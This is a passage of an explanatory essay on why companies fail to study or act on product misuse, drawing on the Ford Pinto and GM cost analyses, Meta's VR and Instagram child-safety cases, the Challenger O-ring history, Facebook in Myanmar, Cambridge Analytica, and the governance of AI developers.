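The experiment imitated real cases, the most famous of which involved the Ford Pinto. In 1972 a Pinto stopped on a California freeway and another car hit it from behind. The petrol tank caught fire, killing the driver and severely burning Richard Grimshaw, who was 13. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the judge reduced to $3.5 million.

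Ford had estimated in a memo that a fuel-system change would cost $11 a car, or $137.5 million in total, and bring benefits of $49.6 million, with each death by burning valued at $200,000. The memo became a symbol of corporate callousness, although it concerned rollover fires and Ford had prepared it in response to a proposed federal regulation. The $200,000 came from typical court awards, which mostly replace a dead person's income. Viscusi considers using such awards to value deaths a serious mistake, because the amounts people will pay to reduce their risk of dying imply a far higher value.

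General Motors made the same mistake in 1973, when an engineer calculated that preventing all deaths from fuel fires was worth about $2.20 per new car. A Los Angeles jury saw this figure in 1999, in a case about six people who were burned when a speeding drunk driver hit their Chevrolet Malibu. Moving the fuel tank would have cost $8.59 a car. The jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages, which the judge cut to about $1.1 billion. Viscusi calculates that, at a more realistic value of $7 million per life, the change would have been worth $77 a car. So the jurors may have overreacted to the fact that GM had done an analysis at all, but they were right that it set the value of a life too low.

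Viscusi believes that such cases taught car companies to stop writing analyses. His main evidence is GM's ignition switch, which could slip out of position while the car was moving, cutting the power and disabling the airbags. GM staff had classified the faulty switch as a matter of customer convenience, and the company did not begin its recall until February 2014. In a confidential memo that became public with a government order that year, GM told staff to keep "judgment words" out of reports and presentations. These included "defect", "dangerous", "problem" and "safety", as well as "deathtrap", "Corvair-like" and "you're toast".

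Some of the advice was reasonable, since a colleague learns more from a description of when the engine cuts out than from the word "deathtrap". But a writer who has to avoid the word "safety" will find it hard to explain why a problem is urgent. GM's chief executive later testified that the company had estimated the cost of a recall at $100 million in 2007. Viscusi found no sign that anyone had weighed this cost against the lives at risk. At the $9.1 million per life that US transport officials were using, even the 13 deaths that GM first acknowledged would have justified the recall. By January 2015, the administrator of GM's compensation fund had accepted 50 death claims.

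Viscusi concedes that nobody has established a causal link between GM's fear of lawsuits and its attitude to safety. A second GM memo makes such a link plausible. Written for people who drove company vehicles, it gave "This is a lawsuit waiting to happen" as an example of what not to write. The switch and the fuel tanks were ordinary safety problems that involved no misuse by the owner. A similar fear could affect misuse research at least as much, since a company that never studies a misuse can still blame the person who misused the product.

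### Meta's virtual reality research

The most detailed public allegations that lawyers prevented misuse research concern Meta. On 9 September 2025, two former Meta researchers testified to a US Senate subcommittee. One of them, Savage (2025), said in *Statement of Cayce Savage* that in 2022 she became the first researcher dedicated to studying whether Meta's virtual reality software was safe for children, eight years after Meta bought the headset maker Oculus. She said she often saw or heard about adults soliciting children for sex and nude photographs.

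According to Savage, Meta assigned her a lawyer who decided what research she could do and checked that her reports would not create "risk" if they became public. She was told not to investigate the kinds of harm children were experiencing. She could not tell the senators what share of children were affected, because Meta had not allowed her to find out.

*Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn* (2025) gave a similar account of research on adults. In an early study, 44% of virtual reality users reported some harm in the previous three weeks, from rudeness to sexual advances. Sattizahn said that Meta then removed the questions about emotional and psychological harm from his later research because it considered the answers too risky to know. He also said that the company had outside contractors hold reports of harm so that it could claim not to know about them, and that it told him to erase evidence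 that children in Germany had received demands for sex acts.

A US privacy law may have made ignorance about children especially attractive. It restricts the data that online services can collect from children under 13, but for services aimed at a general audience it applies only when the company actually knows a user's age. Learning a user's age can therefore leave the company worse off, as in the version of negligence in which information has a negative value. Savage said that acknowledging the children would have forced Meta to remove them, which would have lowered the user numbers it reports to shareholders. Ten members of the U.S. Senate (2025) wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that Meta's lawyers had reportedly cited avoiding such knowledge as a reason to refuse studies.

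Meta called the claims "nonsense" in a statement quoted by Roll Call's *Whistleblowers tell Senate panel Meta hid VR harms*. It said that the leaked documents had been selected to create a false story and that there was never a "blanket prohibition" on research with young people. It also said that it had approved nearly 180 studies related to its virtual reality division since the start of 2022, on issues including youth safety and well-being.

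Meta's statement and the testimony could both be literally true. A company can approve 180 studies and still refuse a study of how often adults proposition children, and Meta did not say how many proposals it had turned down or changed. The witnesses may also have had grievances. Meta fired Sattizahn in 2024, and Senator Chuck Grassley suggested at the hearing that this was retaliation (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Hidden Harms*, 2026). But six current and former employees made disclosures, with documents, and the senators describe a written policy that required extra review of research on sensitive subjects such as suicide and bullying. Lawyers probably stopped or weakened some safety research. The allegation that Meta had evidence destroyed needs more proof than the testimony provides.

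Court records about a different subject, teenagers' mental health, support part of the account. Meta wanted to keep four internal documents from 2022 and 2023 confidential as legal advice. The D.C. Superior Court's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*, from October 2025, describes lawyers advising researchers to "remove", "block" and "limit" research because of the risk from lawsuits. Judge Yvonne Williams ruled that Meta had to hand the documents over. She found probable cause to believe that Meta had used the advice to obscure its liability, but did not decide whether it had. Meta replied that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

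In January 2026, two courts in California reviewed the same documents and let Meta keep them confidential. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice's *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), which supports Meta, quotes their reasoning. One noted that the versions from before and after the lawyers' advice both still existed. The other held that lawyers may confidentially advise on the direction of future research, provided nobody destroys evidence or conceals it in litigation. In July 2026, the District of Columbia's highest court refused to overturn Williams's orders, according to MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026), so the courts remain divided.

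The business groups argue that companies need frank legal advice and, correctly, that lawyers routinely warn staff against careless wording. But the California rule also protects a lawyer who advises a company never to ask a question. Deleting embarrassing survey results can be illegal, but a company that cancels the survey beforehand has no results to delete.

### Protecting risk analyses in court

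In *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, Viscusi proposes giving companies legal protection for their analyses. A company would have to follow the procedures that federal agencies use for new regulations, including the value the government places on a life. If the analysis showed that a safety feature was not worth its cost, the company could use the analysis as a defence, but a plaintiff could not introduce it separately. Companies might eventually file their analyses with the government for approval.

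One obvious objection is that this would shield a company that knew about a danger and did nothing. Viscusi partly addresses this by removing all protection from an analysis that favoured a safety feature the company then left out. His examples suggest that this limit would work. With realistic values for a life, the analyses would have favoured both the safer GM fuel tank and the ignition switch recall, so GM could not have hidden either analysis after deciding to do nothing.

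The limit is only as reliable as the company's estimates. Car makers have decades of crash statistics, but the likelihood of a new misuse is often a guess. In the earlier example of a $3 million study, changing the chance of a disaster from 2% to 1% reversed the decision. A company that wanted protection could choose the lower figure, and the victims might never see the analysis they would need to challenge it. Requiring companies to file the analysis before anyone was hurt would make this harder, since officials could question the estimate and later compare it with what happened.

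The proposal would also do little for the research at issue in the Meta case. Savage wanted to find out how often children were harmed, which must be known before anyone can compare the cost of a safeguard with its benefits. A survey like hers contains no such comparison, so the proposal would not protect it. Extending the protection to every internal study of harm would cover her survey, but would also deprive victims of some of the best evidence available to them. In 2005 Congress reached a compromise for hospitals by protecting the safety analyses they share with approved outside organisations but not the patients' medical records. A similar rule for products would protect a team's opinions about what went wrong but let plaintiffs obtain the figures. That might have reassured GM's engineers, but the lawyers at Meta allegedly feared the figures themselves.

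Courts could instead allow punitive damages against a company that avoided a study because of what it might find. This would make deliberate ignorance as expensive as knowledge without hiding anything from jurors. But the company's motive would be hard to prove. Under the California ruling, plaintiffs may tell a jury that a company stopped researching a subject, but they may not see the legal advice that could explain why.

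## How warnings about misuse get lost inside organisations

A warning can also fail when no lawyer is involved. The best-documented example is the Challenger accident, which did not involve misuse. Engineers had been warning for more than eight years about a joint in the space shuttle's booster rockets. On 28 January 1986 one of these joints failed, and Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven astronauts.

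### The booster joint

Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint in the Space Shuttle's booster rockets, with the second as a backup for the first. The designers expected no hot gas to reach either of them. In 1977 a test showed that the joint opened slightly under pressure when it should have closed. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable". He then drafted two memos, which his branch chief signed and sent to a superior. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found no reply to either memo.

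Gas first damaged an O-ring in a space shuttle booster during a flight in November 1981, but nobody reported it at the top-level review before the next flight. After a flight in February 1984 damaged two rings, engineers calculated that gas could erode at most 0.090 inches of a ring. A laboratory test had shown that a ring missing 0.095 inches still sealed. Nobody had originally expected any damage, but there was now an official limit for it, with a margin of about 5%.

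In April 1985 a booster's sealing ring eroded by 0.171 inches and never sealed, although its backup held. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, imposed a "launch constraint", a formal bar on flying until someone had resolved the problem or justified going ahead. He then waived it for six consecutive flights. He thought the ring had been badly seated and that the leak test had missed this because its pressure was too low, so later tests used a higher pressure. But high-pressure tests also blew holes in the putty that shielded the rings from hot gas. As NASA raised the pressure in two steps, the share of flights with damage to this type of joint rose from 12% to 56% and then to 88%.

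The sociologist Diane Vaughan (1998), in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, calls this process the normalisation of deviance, the gradual acceptance of a warning sign because nothing has yet gone wrong. Each time a ring came back damaged, the engineers treated it as a new risk, analysed it, found a cause peculiar to that flight and fixed it. The rings often came back undamaged from the next few flights. When damage appeared again, the engineers compared it with the damage they had already accepted, rather than with the original design, which allowed none. Vaughan thinks damage on every flight, or a sudden increase, might have shaken their confidence. Following every procedure also reassured them that their conclusions were sound.

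People outside the group could have stopped this, but they knew little about it. Vaughan attributes this to structural secrecy, in which division of labour and reporting lines cause information about risk to be lost without anyone meaning to hide it. The shuttle had 60 million parts, and senior reviewers could question only what the specialists on each part chose to present. After the coldest flight so far, in January 1985, an 18-page briefing said that low temperatures made gas leaks more likely. By the top-level review nine days later, the briefing had been cut to one chart that did not mention temperature.

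The officials who approved Challenger's launch did not know about the launch constraint or the six waivers, according to the Presidential Commission. Five days before the launch, NASA's tracking system listed the O-ring problem as closed. Brian Russell, an engineer at the booster manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, had drafted the request to close it while he was still working on a repair. When the Commission asked why, he said, "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy testified that he had rejected the request and that the entry was a mistake.

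On the evening before the Challenger launch, 34 people in Utah, Alabama and Florida discussed the cold forecast by telephone. Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting. NASA managers found errors in the engineers' hastily prepared charts and challenged them unusually harshly. Thiokol's staff then left the line to confer. Its executives overruled the engineers and, back on the call, recommended launching. The engineers still objected, but nobody at the other sites knew this. The engineers also did not know that people at those sites had expected a delay.

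Before the Challenger launch, the engineers had the data to convince NASA but had not put them together, though several said afterwards that they had lacked the data. The discussion compared only the flights with damaged O-rings, which showed no clear pattern. Including the undamaged flights would have shown that damage occurred on all 4 flights with joint temperatures of 63°F or less, but on only 3 of the 20 at 66°F or more. On the morning of the launch the joint was at 31°F.

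### Mistake or calculation

The first popular explanation for the Challenger disaster was that NASA's managers had knowingly risked the astronauts' lives. The shuttle programme relied on income from launching commercial satellites, so delays cost it money. Vaughan calls the theory behind this explanation the "amoral calculator" model, in which managers break rules whenever the expected gain exceeds the expected penalty.

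Vaughan rejected this explanation for Challenger after working through a collection of more than 200,000 NASA and contractor documents. In her reading, the managers whom the public accused of breaking rules had followed them. Pressure to launch mattered because it shaped what seemed reasonable to them, so halting flights for months of tests never looked necessary. She also cites a review of 17 cases of misconduct by public bodies, only 2 of which showed a careful weighing of costs and benefits. She accepts that the explanation may fit other cases, but one scholar of the Pinto case told her that even Ford's calculation may have seemed "simply good business" to those who made it.

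The Commission was harsher. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall centre, reports its finding that managers there and at Thiokol knew or should have known that the joints were hazardous, and did not tell senior officials. The two accounts conflict directly on one point, because the Commission says that NASA's rules required Marshall to report launch constraints to the next level up. Stanley Reinartz, Marshall's shuttle project manager, confirmed that he decided not to take Thiokol's concerns higher that evening. NASA headquarters had received a briefing on the history of ring damage in August 1985, which the Commission considered detailed enough to require action before the next flight.

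Vaughan's explanation is convincing for the years of drift, when even Roger Boisjoly, the Thiokol engineer who wrote the most alarming memos, had reasons to think it was safe to fly in normal weather. It is less convincing for the evening before the launch, when people who knew the seals well objected and a manager chose whom to tell. The two explanations call for different remedies. The threat of a fine may change the mind of a manager who is weighing costs and benefits, but will do little to one who believes the product is safe.

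### What twenty quiet launches prove

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the Challenger disaster, compared NASA's reasoning to Russian roulette because NASA took each safe return as evidence that the next flight would be safer. Companies can reason the same way about misuse, but a short calculation shows that a clean record is weak evidence of safety.

Suppose a company has launched 20 versions of a product without serious misuse. If each launch independently has the same chance *p* of leading to serious misuse, the chance that all 20 avoid it is (1 − *p*)²⁰. This chance is 5% when *p* is about 14%, and smaller if *p* is higher, so statisticians call 14% the 95% upper bound on *p*. Dividing 3 by the number of launches gives a close approximation, here 15%, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

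The true chance may be far below 14%, but the company cannot rule out serious misuse in one launch out of seven from its record alone. It would need about 300 quiet launches to bring the bound down to 1%. NASA had flown 24 shuttle missions without losing a shuttle before the Challenger disaster, which gives a bound of about 12%.

Even this modest conclusion holds only if the chance of failure stays the same from launch to launch. That was already doubtful for NASA, since Challenger's joint was 22 degrees colder than on any earlier flight. It is more doubtful for a product that gets more capable with every version. Suppose the chance of serious misuse is 0.1% at the first launch and grows by a quarter with each later one, because each version is more useful to criminals. There is a 70% chance that the first 20 launches will all pass without serious misuse. But at the 25th launch the chance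 of serious misuse is 21%, well above the upper bound that the first 20 seemed to establish.

People can also learn new ways to misuse a product that hasn't changed. Hyundai and Kia had sold cars without immobilisers for about a decade before online videos taught people how to steal them. Each earlier model year would have seemed reassuring, but all of them had the same weakness, so the launches were not independent evidence that the cars were secure.

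Another problem is that the formula counts every quiet launch as a success. A shuttle flight is over once the crew has landed, but a product may stay in use for years, and somebody may find a harmful use for it next month. A launch may also be quiet only because victims did not know what had happened to them or whom to tell.

### Who is supposed to look

NASA and Thiokol agreed that the joint was their responsibility, but modern software often combines components from several companies, each of which can reasonably think that misuse is somebody else's problem. David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed engineers about this for a 2023 paper. According to the summary in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), they found that people took responsibility only for the components they directly controlled, which could mean ignoring harm elsewhere in the chain.

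Suppose one company makes software that imitates voices, another builds it into an app for recording audiobooks, and a customer uses the app to impersonate a grandson who needs bail money. The software maker cannot see what happens in the app, the app's developers may assume the software came with safeguards, and both companies can point to terms of use that forbid fraud. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) calls the result a "nobody's fault" environment. It also mentions that US regulators fined the phone company Lingo Telecom $1 million for transmitting AI-generated calls that imitated President Biden's voice. Fining a phone company may do little to make the people who design voice software study its misuse.

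Information also gets lost between companies. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why the organisation that ends up using an AI system may not know its risks. Suppliers may keep what they know to themselves, probably for commercial reasons. They may not realise they have created a risk. Or the risk may come from a combination of components and appear only when someone uses the finished system. This resembles structural secrecy at NASA, except that the companies have no shared boss who could demand the full briefing.

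Dividing the work is often sensible, since the maker of a general-purpose component cannot study every product that might contain it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes dividing responsibility according to what each company contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. In the voice example, the app's developers are best placed to notice a customer who makes a hundred short recordings pleading for money, and the maker of the voice software could add a hidden mark that identifies its recordings. Problems arise when neither company has asked what the other is doing.

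Developers also pass responsibility on to users. Those questioned for *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019) wanted to prevent harm but held users mainly responsible for it. They thought of harm mostly as physical injury, which leaves out fraud and much harassment.

The habit of blaming users is older than computers. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes how early factory owners and machine designers blamed injuries on workers who misused the machines. Engineers eventually designed machines that would not run until the worker had taken the necessary safety step. Calling an injury "misuse" was accurate in a narrow sense, but it discouraged people from looking for a better design.

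### Safety staff who cannot say no

A company can avoid some of this confusion by assigning one team to study misuse. Whether its warnings change anything depends on what happens when the team disagrees with the people launching the product. Kroll and colleagues argue that safety reviewers at AI companies generally cannot veto a launch, and that managers reward releases and growth. Their argument is based on earlier research and past disasters, so it is better evidence of how safety staff lose arguments than of how often they lose them.

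Silicon Valley Bank is one example. Its risk department ran a stress test which showed that a rise in interest rates would hurt the bank's bond holdings. The department responded by changing the model's assumptions, apparently because that was easier than changing the bank's investments. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss, which set off a run that destroyed it.

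Appointing an official critic may not help much. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which a team member played devil's advocate, but this had limited effect when the others saw the objections as part of a procedure. Sincere objections can fail too. A congressional investigation of the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed in 2018 and again in 2019, found that managers at the US aviation regulator had overruled their own engineers' concerns about how the agency certified the aircraft.

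Technology companies give staff the power to delay a launch when the danger is an outage. Under a system that Google helped to popularise, executives agree in advance how much downtime a service may have. If the service exceeds that limit, the engineers responsible for reliability can hold back new features. Executives can usually override them, but the process is deliberately awkward. An outage loses the company money straight away, which makes the agreement easier to keep. The harm from misuse often falls on strangers, so executives have less reason to accept a similar constraint.

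There are good arguments against giving a misuse team an absolute veto. Staff whose only job is to prevent harm may block useful products, and OpenAI's fears about GPT-2 show that informed people can overestimate a danger. An executive who hears the warning and launches anyway may be right. But a purely advisory team has to persuade someone who will miss a deadline if they agree, and it may never learn why its advice was rejected.

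Companies do cancel AI projects, but often for reasons unrelated to ethics, according to *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026), which draws on a database of AI incidents and a survey of practitioners. The possible reasons it lists include misuse, but also poor data, high costs, legal concerns and weak customer demand. A safety team that wants to stop a project may therefore have more success if it seeks support from the finance team than if it writes a longer report.

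### Are AI companies repeating the pattern?

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) argues that the companies building the most capable AI systems share four tendencies with NASA: pressure to launch, false confidence from earlier successes, structural secrecy, and outside oversight that loses its independence. A model that passes its tests and causes no disaster makes the next one easier to approve. Safety researchers and product managers work in separate teams, and the companies largely write and enforce their own safety rules. The paper concludes that a company could complete every safety procedure and still drift towards a disaster.

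Kroll and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by comparing AI development with disasters including Chernobyl and the 737 MAX. They stress that a system can cause harm even when all its parts work as intended. A model can score well on a safety test and still be dangerous, because the danger also depends on who uses it, what they use it for, and who can intervene.

Some evidence suggests that these tendencies already affect AI companies, but it is not conclusive. Barkett and colleagues point to safety researchers who resigned and publicly accused their employers of putting products first, but people who leave in protest are not a random sample of staff. Barkett and colleagues also chose their three historical cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly. All three ended in accidents, so they cannot show how often similar organisations avoid accidents. Barkett and colleagues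 acknowledge that the evidence also fits companies that are learning under difficult conditions, and that "consistency is not proof". AI companies also discuss these dangers far more openly than NASA or Boeing did.

Changes to a company's safety policy may show whether it is learning or letting its standards slip. A company that is learning should change its policy after new information about risks, while one whose standards are slipping should loosen its rules after competitors' launches. Anyone could check the published versions of the policy for these patterns, although a company may also loosen a rule because new evidence shows it is unnecessary.

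The Challenger story needs more caution when applied to misuse than to accidents. A fraudster who meets a new safeguard looks for a way round it and may tell others, whereas rubber seals badly in the cold whatever engineers decide. NASA's engineers lowered their standard by accepting more and more damage, but a company can keep the same standard against misuse and still become less safe, because the people it is guarding against have become better at getting round its safeguards.

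Misuse is also harder to measure than a mechanical fault. NASA recovered most of its boosters from the sea, and engineers could measure the damage to an O-ring in thousandths of an inch. Someone who warns that stalkers will use a product may have only a few victims' stories and common sense. Thiokol's engineers lost their argument partly because NASA wanted numbers, and in a company that also expects numbers, a warning about misuse will usually have fewer to support it.

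The comparison is too pessimistic in other ways. A product with millions of users may generate complaints about minor misuse long before anything terrible happens, while NASA had only 24 flights to learn from. Software is also quicker to change. Apple shortened the AirTag's silent period within five weeks of the first sales, whereas a Thiokol manager expected some of the better repairs to the joint to take several years.

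Structural secrecy applies to misuse more easily than the normalisation of deviance does, because it does not depend on what causes the harm. A manager who condenses 18 pages into one chart can leave out the number of stalking reports as easily as the temperature.

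## Social media companies and misuse of their platforms

Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, had far more chances to learn from experience than NASA did. It had a billion users by 2012, and journalists and charities told it about harm they had seen on the site. Its staff usually had information about misuse but often did little with it.

### Facebook in Myanmar

Few people in Myanmar had internet access before 2014, when foreign phone companies entered the market and the price of a SIM card fell from hundreds of dollars to less than two. Millions of people got online within a few years, mostly by joining Facebook. Buddhist nationalists, and later the army, used it to spread hatred of Muslims, especially the Rohingya, a minority in the west of the country. In August 2017, after attacks by Rohingya militants, the army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson that drove more than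 700,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh.

Visitors told Facebook's staff about the misuse of its platform in Myanmar, so the staff did not need to imagine it. A Reuters investigation in 2018 traced these and other warnings. In November 2013 the journalist Aela Callan met Elliot Schrage, a Facebook vice president, to discuss hate speech in Myanmar. In July 2014 a false rape accusation spread on Facebook and set off riots in Mandalay that killed two people. In 2015 David Madden, a technology entrepreneur who worked in Myanmar, gave a talk at Facebook's headquarters in California and compared its role in the country to that of radio in the Rwandan genocide.

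Facebook had difficulty investigating hateful posts in Myanmar because almost nobody at the company could read them. Messages that Facebook employees sent at the time show that in 2014 the company had one reviewer who knew Burmese, a contractor in Dublin. A second started in early 2015. Two people could not remove most of the hateful posts, or even estimate how many there were. Software helped little, partly because most people in Myanmar typed in a non-standard font. Facebook's translation tool turned one post that called for killing Muslims into a sentence about a rainbow.

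It is less clear how much Facebook's leaders knew. In April 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told Vox that Facebook's systems had detected and stopped messages inciting violence in Myanmar the previous September. Six local organisations replied that they had found and reported the messages themselves, after the messages had been spreading for days. Zuckerberg apologised. He may have been speaking imprecisely, but if he believed what he said, nobody had told him how weak the safeguards were.

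A UN fact-finding mission reported later in 2018 that Facebook had been useful to people spreading hate in Myanmar, where most users thought of it as the internet. The mission called the company's response "slow and ineffective". It did not say how much of the violence the posts had caused, and asked for an independent study to find out. The army could have attacked the Rohingya without Facebook, but it clearly valued the site. The New York Times reported that hundreds of soldiers had run a secret propaganda operation there, partly through pages disguised as fan sites for pop stars.

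Facebook also commissioned a review from Business for Social Responsibility, a consultancy, and published it in November 2018. The company accepted that it had not done enough to stop people using the site to incite violence. By then it had 99 reviewers who knew Burmese.

Facebook's response in Myanmar was a fairly clear failure to investigate and to act, even though other countries may have had similar warnings without a massacre and the comparison with Rwanda may have sounded exaggerated in 2015. Facebook worked in dozens of languages, but it made a profit of about $3.7 billion that year, and hiring a few dozen reviewers would have cost a tiny fraction of that. The reviewers would have been useful even without a massacre, because there was plenty of ordinary hate speech to remove.

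### Cambridge Analytica

From 2007, Facebook let outside developers connect their apps to its site through a programming interface. With a user's permission, an app could collect information about the user and the user's friends, who had not installed the app and usually didn't know about it. In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at Cambridge University, used this access to run a personality quiz. About 270,000 people installed it, and by Facebook's estimate it collected data on up to 87 million. Kogan passed data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that later worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. This broke Facebook's rules, but the interface had allowed him to collect the data.

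The best evidence of what Facebook knew beforehand is an audit from August 2013, which the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) described in a 2019 complaint. Within 30 days, the audited apps had made hundreds of millions of requests for data. One made more than 450 million, about 33 times its number of monthly users. An employee admitted being surprised that Facebook was giving out so much data "for no obvious reason".

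Sandy Parakilas, who handled complaints about developers in 2011 and 2012, has said that he proposed checking what developers did with the data, and that an executive asked him whether he really wanted to see what he would find. Parakilas told this story only after the scandal, which makes it weaker evidence than the audit. But it fits the FTC's finding that Facebook gave developers access without screening them and relied on their promise to follow the rules. The FTC also found that the company considered a developer's financial value when deciding how to punish violations.

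In April 2014 Facebook announced that it would stop apps from collecting data about users' friends, but it gave existing apps a year to adjust, and Kogan collected his data during that year. In September 2015, staff who worked on political advertising asked colleagues to look into Cambridge Analytica, which they called "sketchy". Facebook later said that these staff had suspected the firm of copying public pages, not of using Kogan's data. When The Guardian reported on Kogan's data that December, Facebook asked for assurances that he and Cambridge Analytica had deleted it. Facebook did not tell the people affected until 2018.

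Facebook also failed to inform people outside the company. The US Securities and Exchange Commission found that for more than two years Facebook had told investors that developers might misuse data, although it knew that one already had. Facebook paid $100 million to settle that case in 2019 and $5 billion to settle the FTC's. The FTC's penalty was so large partly because Facebook had already agreed to a 2012 order that dealt with apps collecting friends' data. The FTC had therefore described the weakness two years before Kogan used it. Facebook had not investigated what developers did with the data, and it was slow to act on the part of the problem it did understand.

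It is doubtful whether the data changed many votes. Britain's privacy regulator, which had fined Facebook £500,000, concluded in 2020 that Cambridge Analytica had mostly used common methods and that some of the firm's staff doubted its claims. The people whose data Kogan took still lost control of it, whether or not anyone influenced them.

In September 2026 a jury in Santa Fe, New Mexico, found 26 of 29 public statements by Meta and its executives wilfully deceptive, including nine on its response to Cambridge Analytica, according to *Eight Years On, Cambridge Analytica Scandal Catches Up With Meta* (Hendrix, 2026). The jurors assumed that 11 statements in major news outlets had reached all 2.1 million people in the state and that the other 15 had reached its roughly 1.4 million Facebook users, which gave almost 44 million violations. At the legal maximum of $5,000 each, the penalty would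 have exceeded $219 billion. In October Judge Francis Mathew set it at $25 billion, or about $570 per violation.

Meta says that it does not sell user data and that the state never proved anyone was misled. It expects to win on appeal. Legal experts interviewed for *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed* (Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026) said the count is the weakest part of the judgment because it includes people who may never have seen the statements. The penalty is for what the company said rather than for failing to check on developers, so a company could avoid a similar one by saying less in public, without studying misuse more closely.

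### Adults who use Instagram to reach children

New Mexico brought a separate case against Meta in December 2023 over the safety of children on Facebook and Instagram. State investigators had created accounts posing as children and documented the sexual solicitations they received and how Meta responded, according to PBS News' *Jury finds Meta's platforms are harmful to children*. The investigators could show that adults were using the platforms to approach children, but not how much Meta's own software contributed.

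The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) quotes an internal company test from June 2019, which found that users who followed minors' accounts got recommendations for similar accounts. Of the people Instagram recommended to "groomers", 26% were teenagers. In October 2020 an employee wrote in a chat that People You May Know, a feature that suggests new contacts, was responsible for 80% of the rule-breaking connections between adults and minors.

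The 26% is hard to interpret because the court's findings do not give the equivalent figure for ordinary adults. If teenagers also made up 26% of the people recommended to everyone else, the software was not recommending them disproportionately to groomers, although it was still helping groomers find them. The 80% comes from a single chat message. Even so, the documents predate the lawsuit and show that staff had thought of the misuse and measured it. In the allegations about Meta's virtual reality research, by contrast, lawyers stopped staff from asking.

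Internal warnings about misuse also reached executives at least once. In October 2021, Arturo Béjar, a former director of engineering who had returned to advise Instagram, wrote to Zuckerberg and other executives. In a company survey, about one in eight users under 16 had reported unwanted sexual advances in the previous week. Meta has objected that such surveys measure what users perceive, not how many posts and messages break its rules. That is true, but children's reports of unwanted advances seem a better measure of this harm than a count of the messages Meta's software caught.

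Meta was weakest at acting on what it found. In March 2021, 21 months after the 2019 test, Instagram began to stop adults from messaging teenagers who did not follow them. More protections followed, and the court accepted that Meta had made significant improvements during the lawsuit. But Meta relies on recommending accounts to get people to spend time on its apps, so each limit on recommendations works against a goal of other teams. Béjar said in court that the product is very good at connecting people with their interests, even when the interest is "little girls".

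In March 2026 a jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law. It counted 75,000 violations, based on how many people under 18 would have stayed off the platforms if they had been properly informed of the risks. At $5,000 each, the penalty came to $375 million. The Cambridge Analytica jury multiplied the number of statements by their possible audience, which largely explains why the penalty in that case was more than 60 times as high.

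Judge Bryan Biedscheid then held a second trial, without a jury. In August 2026 he ruled that the platforms were a public nuisance, a legal term for something that unreasonably interferes with the rights of a whole community. He compared the platforms to a factory and the harm to children to its pollution. He ordered Meta to pay another $567 million into a fund, including $420 million for treatment. Much of the fund is for mental health problems from ordinary use, so even this case is only partly about misuse.

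The rules on adult contact directly address misuse. For five years, Meta may not recommend New Mexico teenagers' accounts to adults they aren't connected to, or let those adults message them. After one proven case of child sexual exploitation, it must disable all of the adult's accounts. A person must review every report of such exploitation within 48 hours. The judge considered recommendations between adults and teenagers the most important cause of grooming and sextortion, in which someone threatens to publish a victim's nude images. He did not ban encryption on Facebook or WhatsApp, because he thought its benefits to other users outweighed the risk.

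Biedscheid also wrote that Meta had spent considerable time explaining how teenagers get round its age checks, yet expressed surprise that they did not use its AI chatbots as instructed. He called malicious or mischievous use of chatbots "not only foreseeable but reasonably expected". If he described Meta's position fairly, the company had learned from one product how teenagers behave but failed to apply that knowledge to the next.

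Meta said that it works to keep people safe and that it has been open about the difficulty of finding and removing bad actors. *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026) reports that the company plans to appeal and that the ruling sets no deadline for introducing the new features. The judgment supports part of Meta's defence. It acknowledges that other companies share the blame, and it cites testimony from the state's own representative that criminals use Snapchat more than any other platform for sextortion.

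### Lawsuits about ordinary use

The two other major social media cases of 2026 mainly concern harm from ordinary use rather than misuse. They are still relevant because they involved the same companies, researchers and lawyers, and because US courts use similar tests for both kinds of harm.

A 20-year-old woman, known in court as K.G.M., sued four companies in Los Angeles. She said she had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, had become addicted, and that this had worsened her anxiety and depression. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial. Her lawyers blamed features such as endless feeds, videos that play automatically, and notifications. The judge told jurors to ignore the content she had watched, because Section 230 protects companies from liability for other people's posts.

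On 25 March 2026 the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent, with ten of the twelve jurors siding with the plaintiff, K.G.M. It awarded $3 million in compensation and recommended $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta 70% responsible (Huamani and Ortutay, *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable*, 2026). Meta's share would be $4.2 million, which the company takes in about every eleven minutes, based on its revenue of $201 billion the previous year (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Verdicts against Meta, YouTube reshape legal protections for Big Tech*, 2026). The companies have more reason to worry about the thousands of similar lawsuits still pending than about this award.

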